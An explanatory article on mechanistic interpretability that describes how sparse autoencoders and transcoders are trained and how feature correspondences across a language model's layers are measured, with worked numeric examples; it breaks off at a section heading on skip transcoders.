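# Measuring the coherence of features across a language model's layers with sparse autoencoders and transcoders

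## Transformer layers, features and the meanings of coherence

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does from its internal activity. Two of their main tools for language models are sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are small extra networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active "features" out of many thousands. A language model has dozens of layers, and each usually gets its own set of features, so following a piece of content through the model requires working out which features in one layer correspond to which features in the next. Cross-layer coherence is an umbrella term for measures of these correspondences. Content may pass through several layers unchanged, build up over several layers, or be turned into something else by a later layer, and no single measure detects all of these.

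### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Every token position has a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer adds to it. This running vector is the residual stream. A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP block (short for "multi-layer perceptron"). Leaving out some rescaling steps, the arithmetic is

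$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}),$$

where $x$ is the residual stream on arrival at the layer.

Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds up vectors from those positions, each multiplied by its weight. To continue "The keys on the table" with "are" instead of "is", a model needs information at the position of "table" that "keys" is plural, and attention can move it there. The MLP block processes each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to it, scaled by that number.

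Comparisons between layers often use three quantities. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Correlation also ranges from −1 to 1, but it measures how closely two lists of values, such as the activations of two features on the same tokens, rise and fall together.

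Layers add to the residual stream, so a direction that one layer writes stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. This is the main reason to expect features in neighbouring layers to resemble each other. Some of the resemblance is automatic, since the two layers share much of the same sum.

### Why researchers look past single neurons

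Many neurons seem to represent more than one thing. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they are a main reason for using a second network to find features. In a well-known example, a single neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. A space with $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer represents more than $m$ concepts, some of their directions must overlap, so reading one concept also picks up a little of the others. This interference matters little if the overlapping concepts rarely occur together.

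Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, in which two concepts share one dimension. Let the stored number be $h = f_1 - f_2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. A positive $h$ means the first concept is present, and a negative $h$ means the second is. The scheme fails only if both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each concept occurs independently with probability $p$, this readout explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance of each, which is about 0.99 at $p = 0.01$. A purely linear readout explains at most half, however rare the concepts are. So a concept can be present and recoverable even if a linear test for it does badly.

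Polysemantic neurons don't by themselves prove superposition. If two concepts lie on perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts. The directions are still perpendicular, and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between directions and require that one decoder can recover every concept to a stated accuracy.

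In late 2026 several researchers also began to doubt that neurons mix unrelated meanings as much as the field had assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic examples, and that the cat-and-car neuron responds to pointed, V-shaped contours. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that in a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, nearly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main function and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. For the older GPT-2 XL, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of neurons in 2023 and now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample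 of 500. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the essay's idea of a single meaning is too loose. That seems a fair worry, because a description like "pointed things" can be stretched to cover many unrelated things.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, study what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the token "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Shone and Dunlap also moved neuron outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This matters for coherence because comparing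 a direction at layer 10 with a direction at layer 20 only makes sense if the two layers use something like the same coordinates.

Even if each neuron is readable, there are a lot of them to track from layer to layer. Marks and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that roughly 100 features explained most of a small model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, while it took some 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the Goodfire essay, also describe neurons as sparse. When they kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active expert blocks on each token of a 35-billion-parameter model,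 its loss rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models needed if the same 2.9% rise in loss was allowed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. The argument for learned features now probably rests more on having fewer units to track than on neurons being impossible to interpret.

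### Features and concepts

The idea of a feature as a direction comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which treats the activity $h$ at a layer as approximately a weighted sum:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j c_j(x)\, w_j .$$

Here $c_j(x)$ is the strength of concept $j$ in the input $x$, and $w_j$ is the direction the network uses for it. These directions are not known in advance, so a sparse autoencoder estimates them from recorded activity. The result is a dictionary whose units are called features. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly it activates on an input, and a decoder direction, which it scales by its activation and adds to the reconstruction.

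A concept is a property of the text ("is in French") or a variable in the model's computation, and a feature may or may not correspond to one. Papers use different terms. Shi and colleagues, for instance, call the dictionary unit a latent and keep the word "feature" for what the network itself represents.

A dictionary can describe a model's activity well and still miss the concepts behind it. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues review, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries with exactly 3,200 features on it. Two common types of sparse autoencoder explained about two thirds of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a counterpart in the dictionary at a cosine similarity of 0.8. Another type recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting, so this failure isn't inevitable. In a real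 language model, however, the true directions are unknown, so researchers can't check whether a dictionary has recovered them.

### Four things called coherence

"Feature-level coherence" has no settled meaning. Researchers in this area use "coherence" for at least four different properties, and a high value is good for only some of them.

The oldest comes from sparse coding, the mathematics of writing a signal as a combination of a few vectors out of a large collection. The mutual coherence of a dictionary is the largest overlap between any two of its directions $d_i$ and $d_j$, ignoring sign:

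$$\mu = \max_{i \neq j} \frac{|d_i \cdot d_j|}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}.$$

For this kind of coherence, lower is better. $\mu$ cannot be zero when there are more directions than dimensions. The Welch bound gives a lower limit of $\sqrt{(n-m)/(m(n-1))}$ for $n$ directions in $m$ dimensions. Three directions in a plane reach their limit of 0.5 when they are 120 degrees apart. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the limit is only about 0.035, so the directions in a large dictionary could in principle all be almost perpendicular to each other, though those in a trained dictionary may be far from it.

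Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that high mutual coherence can make many of a sparse autoencoder's features stop activating. They built 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions and mixed a shared component into each to set the expected overlap between pairs. Each data point combined 16 of the directions. With no expected overlap, all the methods they compared worked reasonably well. At an expected overlap of 0.9, a deliberately extreme value, over 95% of the features in a standard TopK sparse autoencoder (which keeps only the largest activations on each input) stopped activating at all at typical sparsity levels. Their own variant, which adds a penalty to stabilise training, still lost about 41%. They argue that the failure occurs because the ideal sparse code is unstable. When many directions nearly coincide, a tiny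 change in the input can change which of them the best code uses, and a sparse autoencoder's simple encoder cannot easily reproduce such abrupt changes.

Mutual coherence is a geometric property that one can compute without looking at any text. Semantic coherence is the degree to which the texts or images that activate a feature share a meaning. Most scores for semantic coherence require human labels or a separate model that judges how similar two inputs are. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) proposes a score that requires neither.

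They first reduce every feature to a switch, which is on for an input if the activation exceeds that feature's average on the training data. Each input then becomes a set of switched-on features. To score a given feature, they gather the inputs for which it is on, draw up to 1,000 random pairs of them, and compute for each pair with sets $A$ and $B$

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of features on in both inputs divided by the number on in either. The average over the pairs is the score, and a feature that is never on gets zero. The intuition is that a feature for bird wings will usually come on together with features for beaks and feathers, so its inputs have a lot in common. A feature that lumps boats with food won't show such a pattern.

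Filus and Pokuciński studied image models, not language models. They trained 18 sparse autoencoders on each of three encoders, DINOv3 (images only) and CLIP and BLIP2 (images with text), using photographs from Mini-ImageNet. They first compared their score with an older one that averages the cosine similarity between an encoder's vectors for the images. The two scores correlated above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 cases on DINOv3, but the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 on CLIP. They attribute the weaker agreement on CLIP to the shape of its vector space, where pairs of images have an average cosine similarity of 0.52 (against 0.07 in DINOv3), so almost any set of images gets a high score on the older measure.

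In the second test, Filus and Pokuciński trained a classifier on the features, switched off the features with the largest weights for a class, and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. Accuracy fell further for autoencoders with higher average scores. With one feature removed, the correlation was 0.84 for DINOv3, 0.78 for CLIP and 0.72 for BLIP2. The older score had higher correlations for DINOv3 (0.88) and BLIP2 (0.82) and a lower one for CLIP (0.72). For CLIP, neither score's correlation was significant with 16 or more features removed. These results are hard to interpret because the autoencoders differed in sparsity. Sparser ones often had both higher scores and larger falls in accuracy, so sparsity may account for part of the link.

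The score may also not carry over to language. It relies on a concept appearing in a typical setting, which is often the case in natural images, and Filus and Pokuciński recommend it especially for those. A feature for the word "not" would activate in texts that share little else, so it might well score badly even though it has only one meaning.

Cross-layer coherence, by contrast, concerns how features in different layers belong together, whatever they mean, so measuring it requires at least two layers. Coherence can also describe generated text, where it means that the sentences fit together and stay on the subject. A reader can judge this without examining the model's internals. It matters in interpretability mostly when researchers push a model's activations along a feature's decoder direction and want to know whether the output is still sensible prose.

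A feature can be very coherent in one of these senses and very incoherent in another. Suppose a feature at layer 12 activates only on dates in legal contracts, which gives it excellent semantic coherence. If the MLP block of layer 13 then adds one vector for "deadline" and another that cancels the date, no feature at layer 14 has a direction like the original one, and a search for its counterpart there fails.

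### Similarity, dependence and influence

Whether the contract-date feature is coherent across layers depends on the kind of measure used. Similarity measures look for matching features in different layers by comparing their directions or their activations on the same text. By these measures, the date feature has no match after layer 13. Influence measures track how much a feature in one layer contributes to the activation of features in the next. The date feature would score well on these because it contributes to activating the "deadline" feature at layer 14, even though the two features are not similar.

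Dependence measures instead start from a single feature that spans several layers because researchers trained its dictionary on all of them together. They measure how much each layer contributes to that feature. A wide spread across layers is consistent with the layers building the feature's content jointly but also, as Shi and colleagues note, with a feature that forms early and that later layers only amplify.

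## Sparse autoencoders

Measures of similarity, dependence and influence all start from a dictionary of features, and the most common way to get one is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE turns a vector $x$ from one place in a language model into a list of feature activations, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

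The rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ are the encoder directions. A feature's pre-activation is the dot product of its encoder direction with $x$, plus a constant bias specific to that feature. The function $\sigma$ turns pre-activations into activations, most of which are zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the decoder directions, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed vector included in every reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

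In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) used an SAE to split the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer into as many as 131,072 features. Finding the best sparse code for a vector is computationally hard, and they deliberately chose a weak method because a stronger algorithm might find features that the language model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as an MLP block, so it should be similarly capable.

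### A forward pass in two dimensions

For example, a dictionary of three features in a plane might have decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), encoder directions equal to the decoder directions, and all biases set to zero. For the input vector (1.2, 1.6), the pre-activations are 1.2, 1.6 and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0.

The simplest choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here it leaves all three features on, and the reconstruction is (2.4, 3.2), twice the input. This happens because the third direction overlaps with the other two, so the same content is counted twice. If $\sigma$ instead keeps only the largest pre-activation, the reconstruction is 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which equals the input.

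The first two features, with activations 1.2 and 1.6, would also reconstruct the input exactly, but at an L0 of 2 instead of 1. Sparsity is therefore the only reason to choose the third feature. This complicates comparisons between layers. If the dictionary at layer 10 has the third feature and the dictionary at layer 11 has only the first two, the third feature's best match in layer 11 has a cosine similarity of only 0.8, even if the content passes between the layers unchanged.

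### A training step

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. The loss has one term for reconstruction and one for sparsity:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

In early SAEs, $S$ is the L1 norm, which equals the sum of the activations because they are never negative. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Decoder directions must have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty without becoming any sparser, by halving every activation and doubling every decoder direction.

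In each training step, the SAE reconstructs a batch of vectors, and the training program computes how a small change in each weight would change the average loss. The program then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and rescales the decoder directions to length 1. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a large set of open dictionaries from Google, was trained with batches of 4,096 vectors.

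The three-feature dictionary can illustrate a training step. If every feature has a bias of −1.6, ReLU sets the first two activations to 0 and the third is 0.4. The reconstruction is then (0.24, 0.32), and its squared error is 2.56, compared with a squared length of 4 for the input. With $\lambda = 1$ and the decoder bias held at zero, the loss as a function of the third activation is $(2 - f_3)^2 + f_3$. Its slope at 0.4 is −2.2, so a larger activation would lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1 (the factor that sets the size of each step), the third feature's bias rises from −1.6 to −1.38 and its encoder direction moves to (0.864, 1.152). The same input now gives the third feature an activation of 1.5.

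At 1.5 the slope is zero, so on this input the training stops, though the exact answer is 2.0. (That it gets there in one step is an accident of the numbers. Real training uses far smaller steps.)

The first two features did not change in this step, because a feature that is off has no effect on the loss. A feature that is off on every input can therefore stay off permanently, and researchers call it dead. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, saw up to 90% of features die without countermeasures. To reduce this, they started the encoder as a copy of the decoder and added a loss term that makes dead features reconstruct whatever the live ones miss. In their largest dictionary, with 16 million features on GPT-4, only 7% were dead. Dead features still have decoder directions, so a match rate computed from directions alone should leave them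 out.

### Shrinkage

The gap between 1.5 and 2.0 in the example is called shrinkage. If a feature should contribute $a$, the activation that minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is $a - \lambda/2$. The L1 penalty lowers each activation by a constant, even when the right features are already active and lowering their activations doesn't increase sparsity.

ReLU adds to the problem because it can switch off features with small positive pre-activations only through a lower bias, which also reduces the activations of the wanted features. This is why 2.0 became 0.4 before the training step.

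In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) attribute shrinkage to using the same number to represent both whether a feature is active and how strongly. The L1 penalty is useful for the first but only harms the second. Their Gated SAE computes the two separately and applies the penalty only to the first. Its reconstructions had almost exactly the right scale, and it typically needed about half as many active features as a standard SAE for similar accuracy.

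It is less clear how much of an L1 dictionary's error comes from shrinkage alone. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats a test from Gao and colleagues that keeps the features an SAE selected for each input and searches for better activations. For an L1 dictionary, this closed 91% of the reconstruction gap and raised activations by nearly a quarter on average. For a TopK dictionary, the average activation did not change. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave each feature of an L1 dictionary a new scale and offset, and recovered only a small part of the advantage of Gated SAEs. They conclude that the penalty also leads to worse feature directions. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a new search for every input can correct much more error than one fixed adjustment per feature.

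For coherence, shrinkage probably matters least to cosine similarity between decoder directions, which ignores activations, and most to influence measures, which multiply by them.

### TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

Gao and colleagues use TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. The loss then needs no sparsity penalty, which would shrink the activations, and L0 is exactly $k$. TopK still doesn't account for overlap between features. With $k = 2$ in the three-feature example, it keeps the activations 1.6 and 2.0, which reconstruct (1.2, 3.2). A different pair would have reconstructed the input, but its pre-activations aren't the two largest, and a single-pass encoder doesn't try other combinations. Training has to move the directions until such cases become rare.

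A fixed $k$ also suits text poorly, because some tokens carry far more content than others. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so the number of active features can vary between inputs. The paper's dictionary used a single feature on some inputs and more than 80 on others. The inputs with very few features were mostly the marker that opens each text, which carries hardly any information. After training, a fixed threshold replaces selection within the batch, so a token's features no longer depend on the rest of the batch.

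JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold $\theta$. A pre-activation above $\theta$ passes through unchanged, and anything below becomes zero. In the example, a threshold of 1.8 keeps the third feature at 2.0 and removes the other two. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train these SAEs with a direct penalty on L0, equal to $\lambda$ times the number of active features.

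Thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in one usually has no effect on the loss for a given input, so the slope is zero. Averaged over many inputs, however, the loss changes smoothly, because some pre-activations always lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use those to estimate the slope. Raising the threshold slightly would turn the feature off on these inputs, which removes a penalty of $\lambda$ for each but increases the reconstruction error. Training raises the threshold if the penalty would fall by more than the error would rise, and lowers it if the error would rise by more.

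On three layers of Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed as well as TopK or slightly better at equal sparsity, and human raters found the features of both about equally interpretable. Bussmann and colleagues report that BatchTopK beats TopK on the two models they tried, while its comparison with JumpReLU on the larger model depends on the measure. The choice between the newer rules therefore makes little difference to accuracy, but it could matter more for coherence. A TopK dictionary activates $k$ features even where the layer holds little information, and some of the extra features may have no counterpart in another layer because they are only there to reach $k$.

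TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries also contain more features that are active on over 10% of tokens, and these tend to be harder to interpret. They make up under 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000 features, but they can be many of the features active on a given token. McDougall and colleagues report that adding a penalty on these frequent features removes them entirely.

### How good is the reconstruction?

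The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ over many inputs. Its size depends on how long the vectors are, which varies enormously from layer to layer, so researchers divide it by the error of a trivial guess, the average vector $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}.$$

FVU stands for fraction of variance unexplained, and $1 - \text{FVU}$ is the explained variance.

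Neither number measures whether the missing part affects the model's predictions. To test this, researchers replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ while the model runs and measure the added next-token loss, which is the increase in the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. McDougall and colleagues find similar FVU for dictionaries on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but consistently more added loss for the residual stream. This makes sense because replacing the residual stream replaces everything the model has computed so far at that position.

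Some papers convert the added loss into "loss recovered", where 100% means no added loss and 0% means the loss after setting the vector to zero. Almost any SAE scores well on this scale, because a model with its residual stream set to zero hardly works at all. The largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained scores 98.2% on GPT-4, but the loss with that dictionary in place is what they would expect from a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

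Korznikov and colleagues found, using artificial data, that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well and still learn the wrong features. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with a separate feature for each possible vector. It could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active feature, but nobody would learn anything from it.

### The unreconstructed remainder

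The error vector $x - \hat{x}$ is the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Wider dictionaries should reduce this error, but apparently can't eliminate it. When Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries, the fit was much better if the curve included a minimum error that remains at any width. The fitted curve puts this minimum at about 20% of the variance with 32 active features and about 18% with 128. These figures are extrapolations from a single layer, five sixths of the way through the model, and *The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes that the original work left open how the curve varies between layers.

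An SAE's error is partly predictable from its input $x$. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted linear maps from $x$ to the error, using about 247,000 vectors from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The maps explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length and, depending on the dictionary, 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector itself. They also found that large dictionaries poorly reconstruct mostly the same tokens as small ones.

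They then split the error into two parts. The part a linear map can predict probably includes features that a wider dictionary would learn. The rest, which they call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in middle layers as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0. SAEs trained directly on the nonlinear error gave worse reconstructions and less interpretable features. Each part raised the model's next-token loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. Searching for better activations on each input barely reduced the nonlinear error, so a poor encoder is not the main cause.

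A coherence score computed on features leaves out the reconstruction error. The error vector has no encoder direction and no activation, so it can't be counted as matched or unmatched with a feature in another layer. If the dictionaries at two layers each explain 80% of the variance and 90% of their features have a counterpart, the 90% describes only the content that the dictionaries capture, and content that both miss does not affect the score.

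A worse problem arises when one layer's SAE captures some content and the next layer's SAE leaves it in the error, because the feature then seems to vanish between the layers although the model still represents it. There is some evidence that this happens, since Engels and colleagues reduced the nonlinear error at a layer by adding a linear prediction from an earlier layer's SAE outputs, which worked better than improving the SAE's feature activations. A match rate should therefore be reported with the explained variance at both layers. If explained variance falls along with the match rate, the lower match rate is weak evidence of a change in the model.

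### Where researchers train SAEs, and the open suites

The same layer can have several dictionaries, each trained on activations from a different place. An SAE on the residual stream is trained on the whole running sum, one on the MLP output only on what that block adds, and one on the attention output on what attention brings in from other positions. This choice affects what it means for a feature to persist across layers. A feature for dates in contracts could appear in the residual-stream dictionaries of ten consecutive layers because one early layer wrote it and nothing removed it. In the MLP-output dictionaries, it should appear only where a block writes it.

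Directions from different sites are also not always comparable. McDougall and colleagues train their attention SAEs on the outputs of the attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention), before a linear map takes those outputs into the residual stream. A decoder direction from such an SAE has to go through the same map before its cosine similarity with a residual-stream direction is meaningful.

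Few researchers have the compute to train a dictionary for every layer of a large model, so most cross-layer work relies on released suites. *Gemma Scope* (2024) covers the Gemma 2 models, and *Llama Scope* (2024) covers Llama 3.1 8B. *Gemma Scope 2* uses JumpReLU and covers the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output instead of reconstructing their own input. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides TopK dictionaries for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Two of these are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many MLP blocks.

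| Suite | Layers | Sites | Features per dictionary | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | all | residual stream, MLP output, attention output | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | four per model | same | 16k, 64k, 256k (and 1m for the residual stream) | 10, 50, 150 |
| Qwen-Scope, five dense models | all | residual stream | 32k to 80k, by model | 50, 100 |
| Qwen-Scope, two mixture-of-experts models | all | residual stream | 32k | 50 |
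| Qwen-Scope, two mixture-of-experts models | all | residual stream | 128k | 100 |

These choices limit studies of coherence. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the wide dictionaries with an L0 of 30 to 60 for finding features linked to a behaviour. The suite has these only at the four selected layers (about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model), so anyone comparing neighbouring layers has to use dictionaries with an L0 of 10 or 100. In the mixture-of-experts part of *Qwen-Scope*, width and L0 change together, so a difference in match rate between the two dictionaries could come from either. The Qwen Team also left out vectors of extreme length, many of them from the first token of a text, so its dictionaries may do badly on that token.

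McDougall and colleagues include extra sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points for one setting at the four layers, so one can check how much two training runs differ. They don't report a match rate between layers. They list as an open problem whether there are persistent features that one can "match up" across adjacent layers.

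## Transcoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are present at one place in a model. It doesn't show how the model computed them from earlier features, because much of that computation happens inside MLP blocks. Transcoders are dictionaries trained to imitate an MLP block, so researchers can use them to follow features through the block. Crosscoders are dictionaries whose features can each span several layers.

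### Why SAE features have no fixed link through an MLP block

Suppose one SAE is trained on the residual stream just before an MLP block and another on the block's output. Ideally, each pair of features would have a single number, the same for every text, that measures how strongly the earlier feature drives the later one. SAEs can't provide this number because a feature's effect on a neuron depends on the neuron's other inputs.

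For example, a neuron might output $\text{ReLU}(u - 2)$, where $u$ is its total input, and a feature for Polish surnames might add 1.5 to $u$. If nothing else contributes, the neuron stays off and the feature has no effect. If other features add 1, the surname feature raises the output from 0 to 0.5, and if they add 2, it raises the output from 0 to 1.5. The surname feature is equally active in all three cases. A feature after the block usually combines many such neurons.

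Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, express this with derivatives. Let $z$ be the activation of the earlier feature, $z'$ that of the later one, and $y$ the activity of the MLP block between them. A standard estimate of the earlier feature's contribution is

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}.$$

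The last factor changes from input to input as neurons switch on and off. An experiment on one text can therefore show that the Polish surname feature activates some later feature in that text, but not whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many texts gives a single number that no longer describes any particular text.

Content that bypasses the block is easier to handle than content that passes through it, because it stays in the residual stream. Leaving normalisation aside, the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction gives its effect on every text.

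### The per-layer transcoder

A per-layer transcoder replaces the block with something easier to analyse. It takes the MLP block's input $x$ and computes

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and its training loss compares the result with the block's real output:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1 .$$

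Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders using ReLU with an L1 penalty. Later work often uses TopK or JumpReLU instead. In every version, a transcoder is itself an MLP, usually much wider than the one it approximates, with few features active at a time.

The fixed weight between two features follows from the way layers add to the residual stream. The vector that arrives at a later MLP block is the sum of the token's embedding (its starting vector), all the attention outputs so far and all the earlier MLP outputs. If a transcoder stands in for one of those earlier blocks, the block's share of the sum is $\sum_i z_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$, where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. Feature $j$ in the later block's transcoder takes the dot product of the whole sum with its encoder direction $e_j$. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the pre-activation of feature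 $j$ is

$$p_j = \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j) + \text{contributions from everything else}.$$

Feature $i$ therefore contributes

$$c_{i \to j} = z_i\, w_{i \to j}, \qquad w_{i \to j} = d_i \cdot e_j .$$

The weight $w_{i \to j}$ depends only on the two trained transcoders, so it is the same for every text. The connection's effect on a given text scales with the activation $z_i$. The transcoders replace the block's nonlinearity with one between each feature's pre-activation and its activation, so the path from one feature's activation to the next feature's pre-activation is linear.

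For example, a feature for contract dates might have the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8), and a later feature for deadlines the encoder direction (1, 0.5). The weight between them is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0. On a text where the date feature has an activation of 3, it contributes 3 to the deadline feature's pre-activation. If everything else, including the bias, contributes −2.5, the deadline feature has an activation of 0.5. If the date activation is 2 and the other contributions are unchanged, the deadline feature stays off. A large weight therefore doesn't guarantee that the earlier feature can switch on the later one.

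Shi and colleagues express the same reservation and add that the weight is a property of the transcoders. It describes the language model only as well as the transcoders approximate its MLP blocks, and the calculation does not bound how much the approximation error distorts a contribution.

Dunefsky and colleagues also take the same dot product with token embeddings instead of decoder directions, and call the result a de-embedding. It lists how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly activate a feature, and computing it requires no input text. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones. Researchers can also compute the weights between all pairs of features in two layers and use statistics over these weights as one measure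 of influence.

### Attention and normalisation

So far, both features belong to the same token position. Attention can also carry a feature's content to a later position. Each attention head multiplies the vector at the source position by a fixed matrix, here $W_{\text{OV}}$, and scales the result by the attention weight $\alpha$ between the two positions. For a single earlier feature, the formula that Dunefsky and colleagues derive becomes

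$$c_{i \to j} = \alpha \; z_i \; (e_j \cdot W_{\text{OV}}\, d_i),$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's activation at the source position. The term in brackets is again the same for every text, but $\alpha$ is not, and the formula takes it as given. A feature that matters because it makes the model attend to a certain word gets no credit for that.

Normalisation affects even features at the same position. Most current models rescale the residual stream before every attention part and MLP block. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, $r(x)$, and multiplies each entry by a learned constant. The constants are harmless because researchers can fold them into the weights of the next step, as *Gemma Scope* does for the input of the MLP blocks. The divisor, however, depends on the whole residual stream, so the contribution is really

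$$c_{i \to j} = \frac{z_i\, w_{i \to j}}{r(x)} .$$

All contributions to feature $j$ at one position are divided by the same number, so the division doesn't change which earlier feature contributes most. That number varies between texts, however, which changes the size of a contribution from one text to another. Gemma 2 also normalises the outputs of its attention and MLP blocks, and the constants in those steps can't be folded away in the same way.

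In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) address both problems by recording the attention weights and divisors when the model runs on a prompt, then treating them as constants in all further calculations for that prompt. The pre-activation of every feature is then exactly a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and reconstruction errors, which makes attribution graphs possible. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use this method with per-layer transcoders on Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. They note that the direct effects are exact only when these values are held constant, so a fixed weight between two features is best understood as one factor in an effect that also depends on the prompt.

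### The skip transcoder

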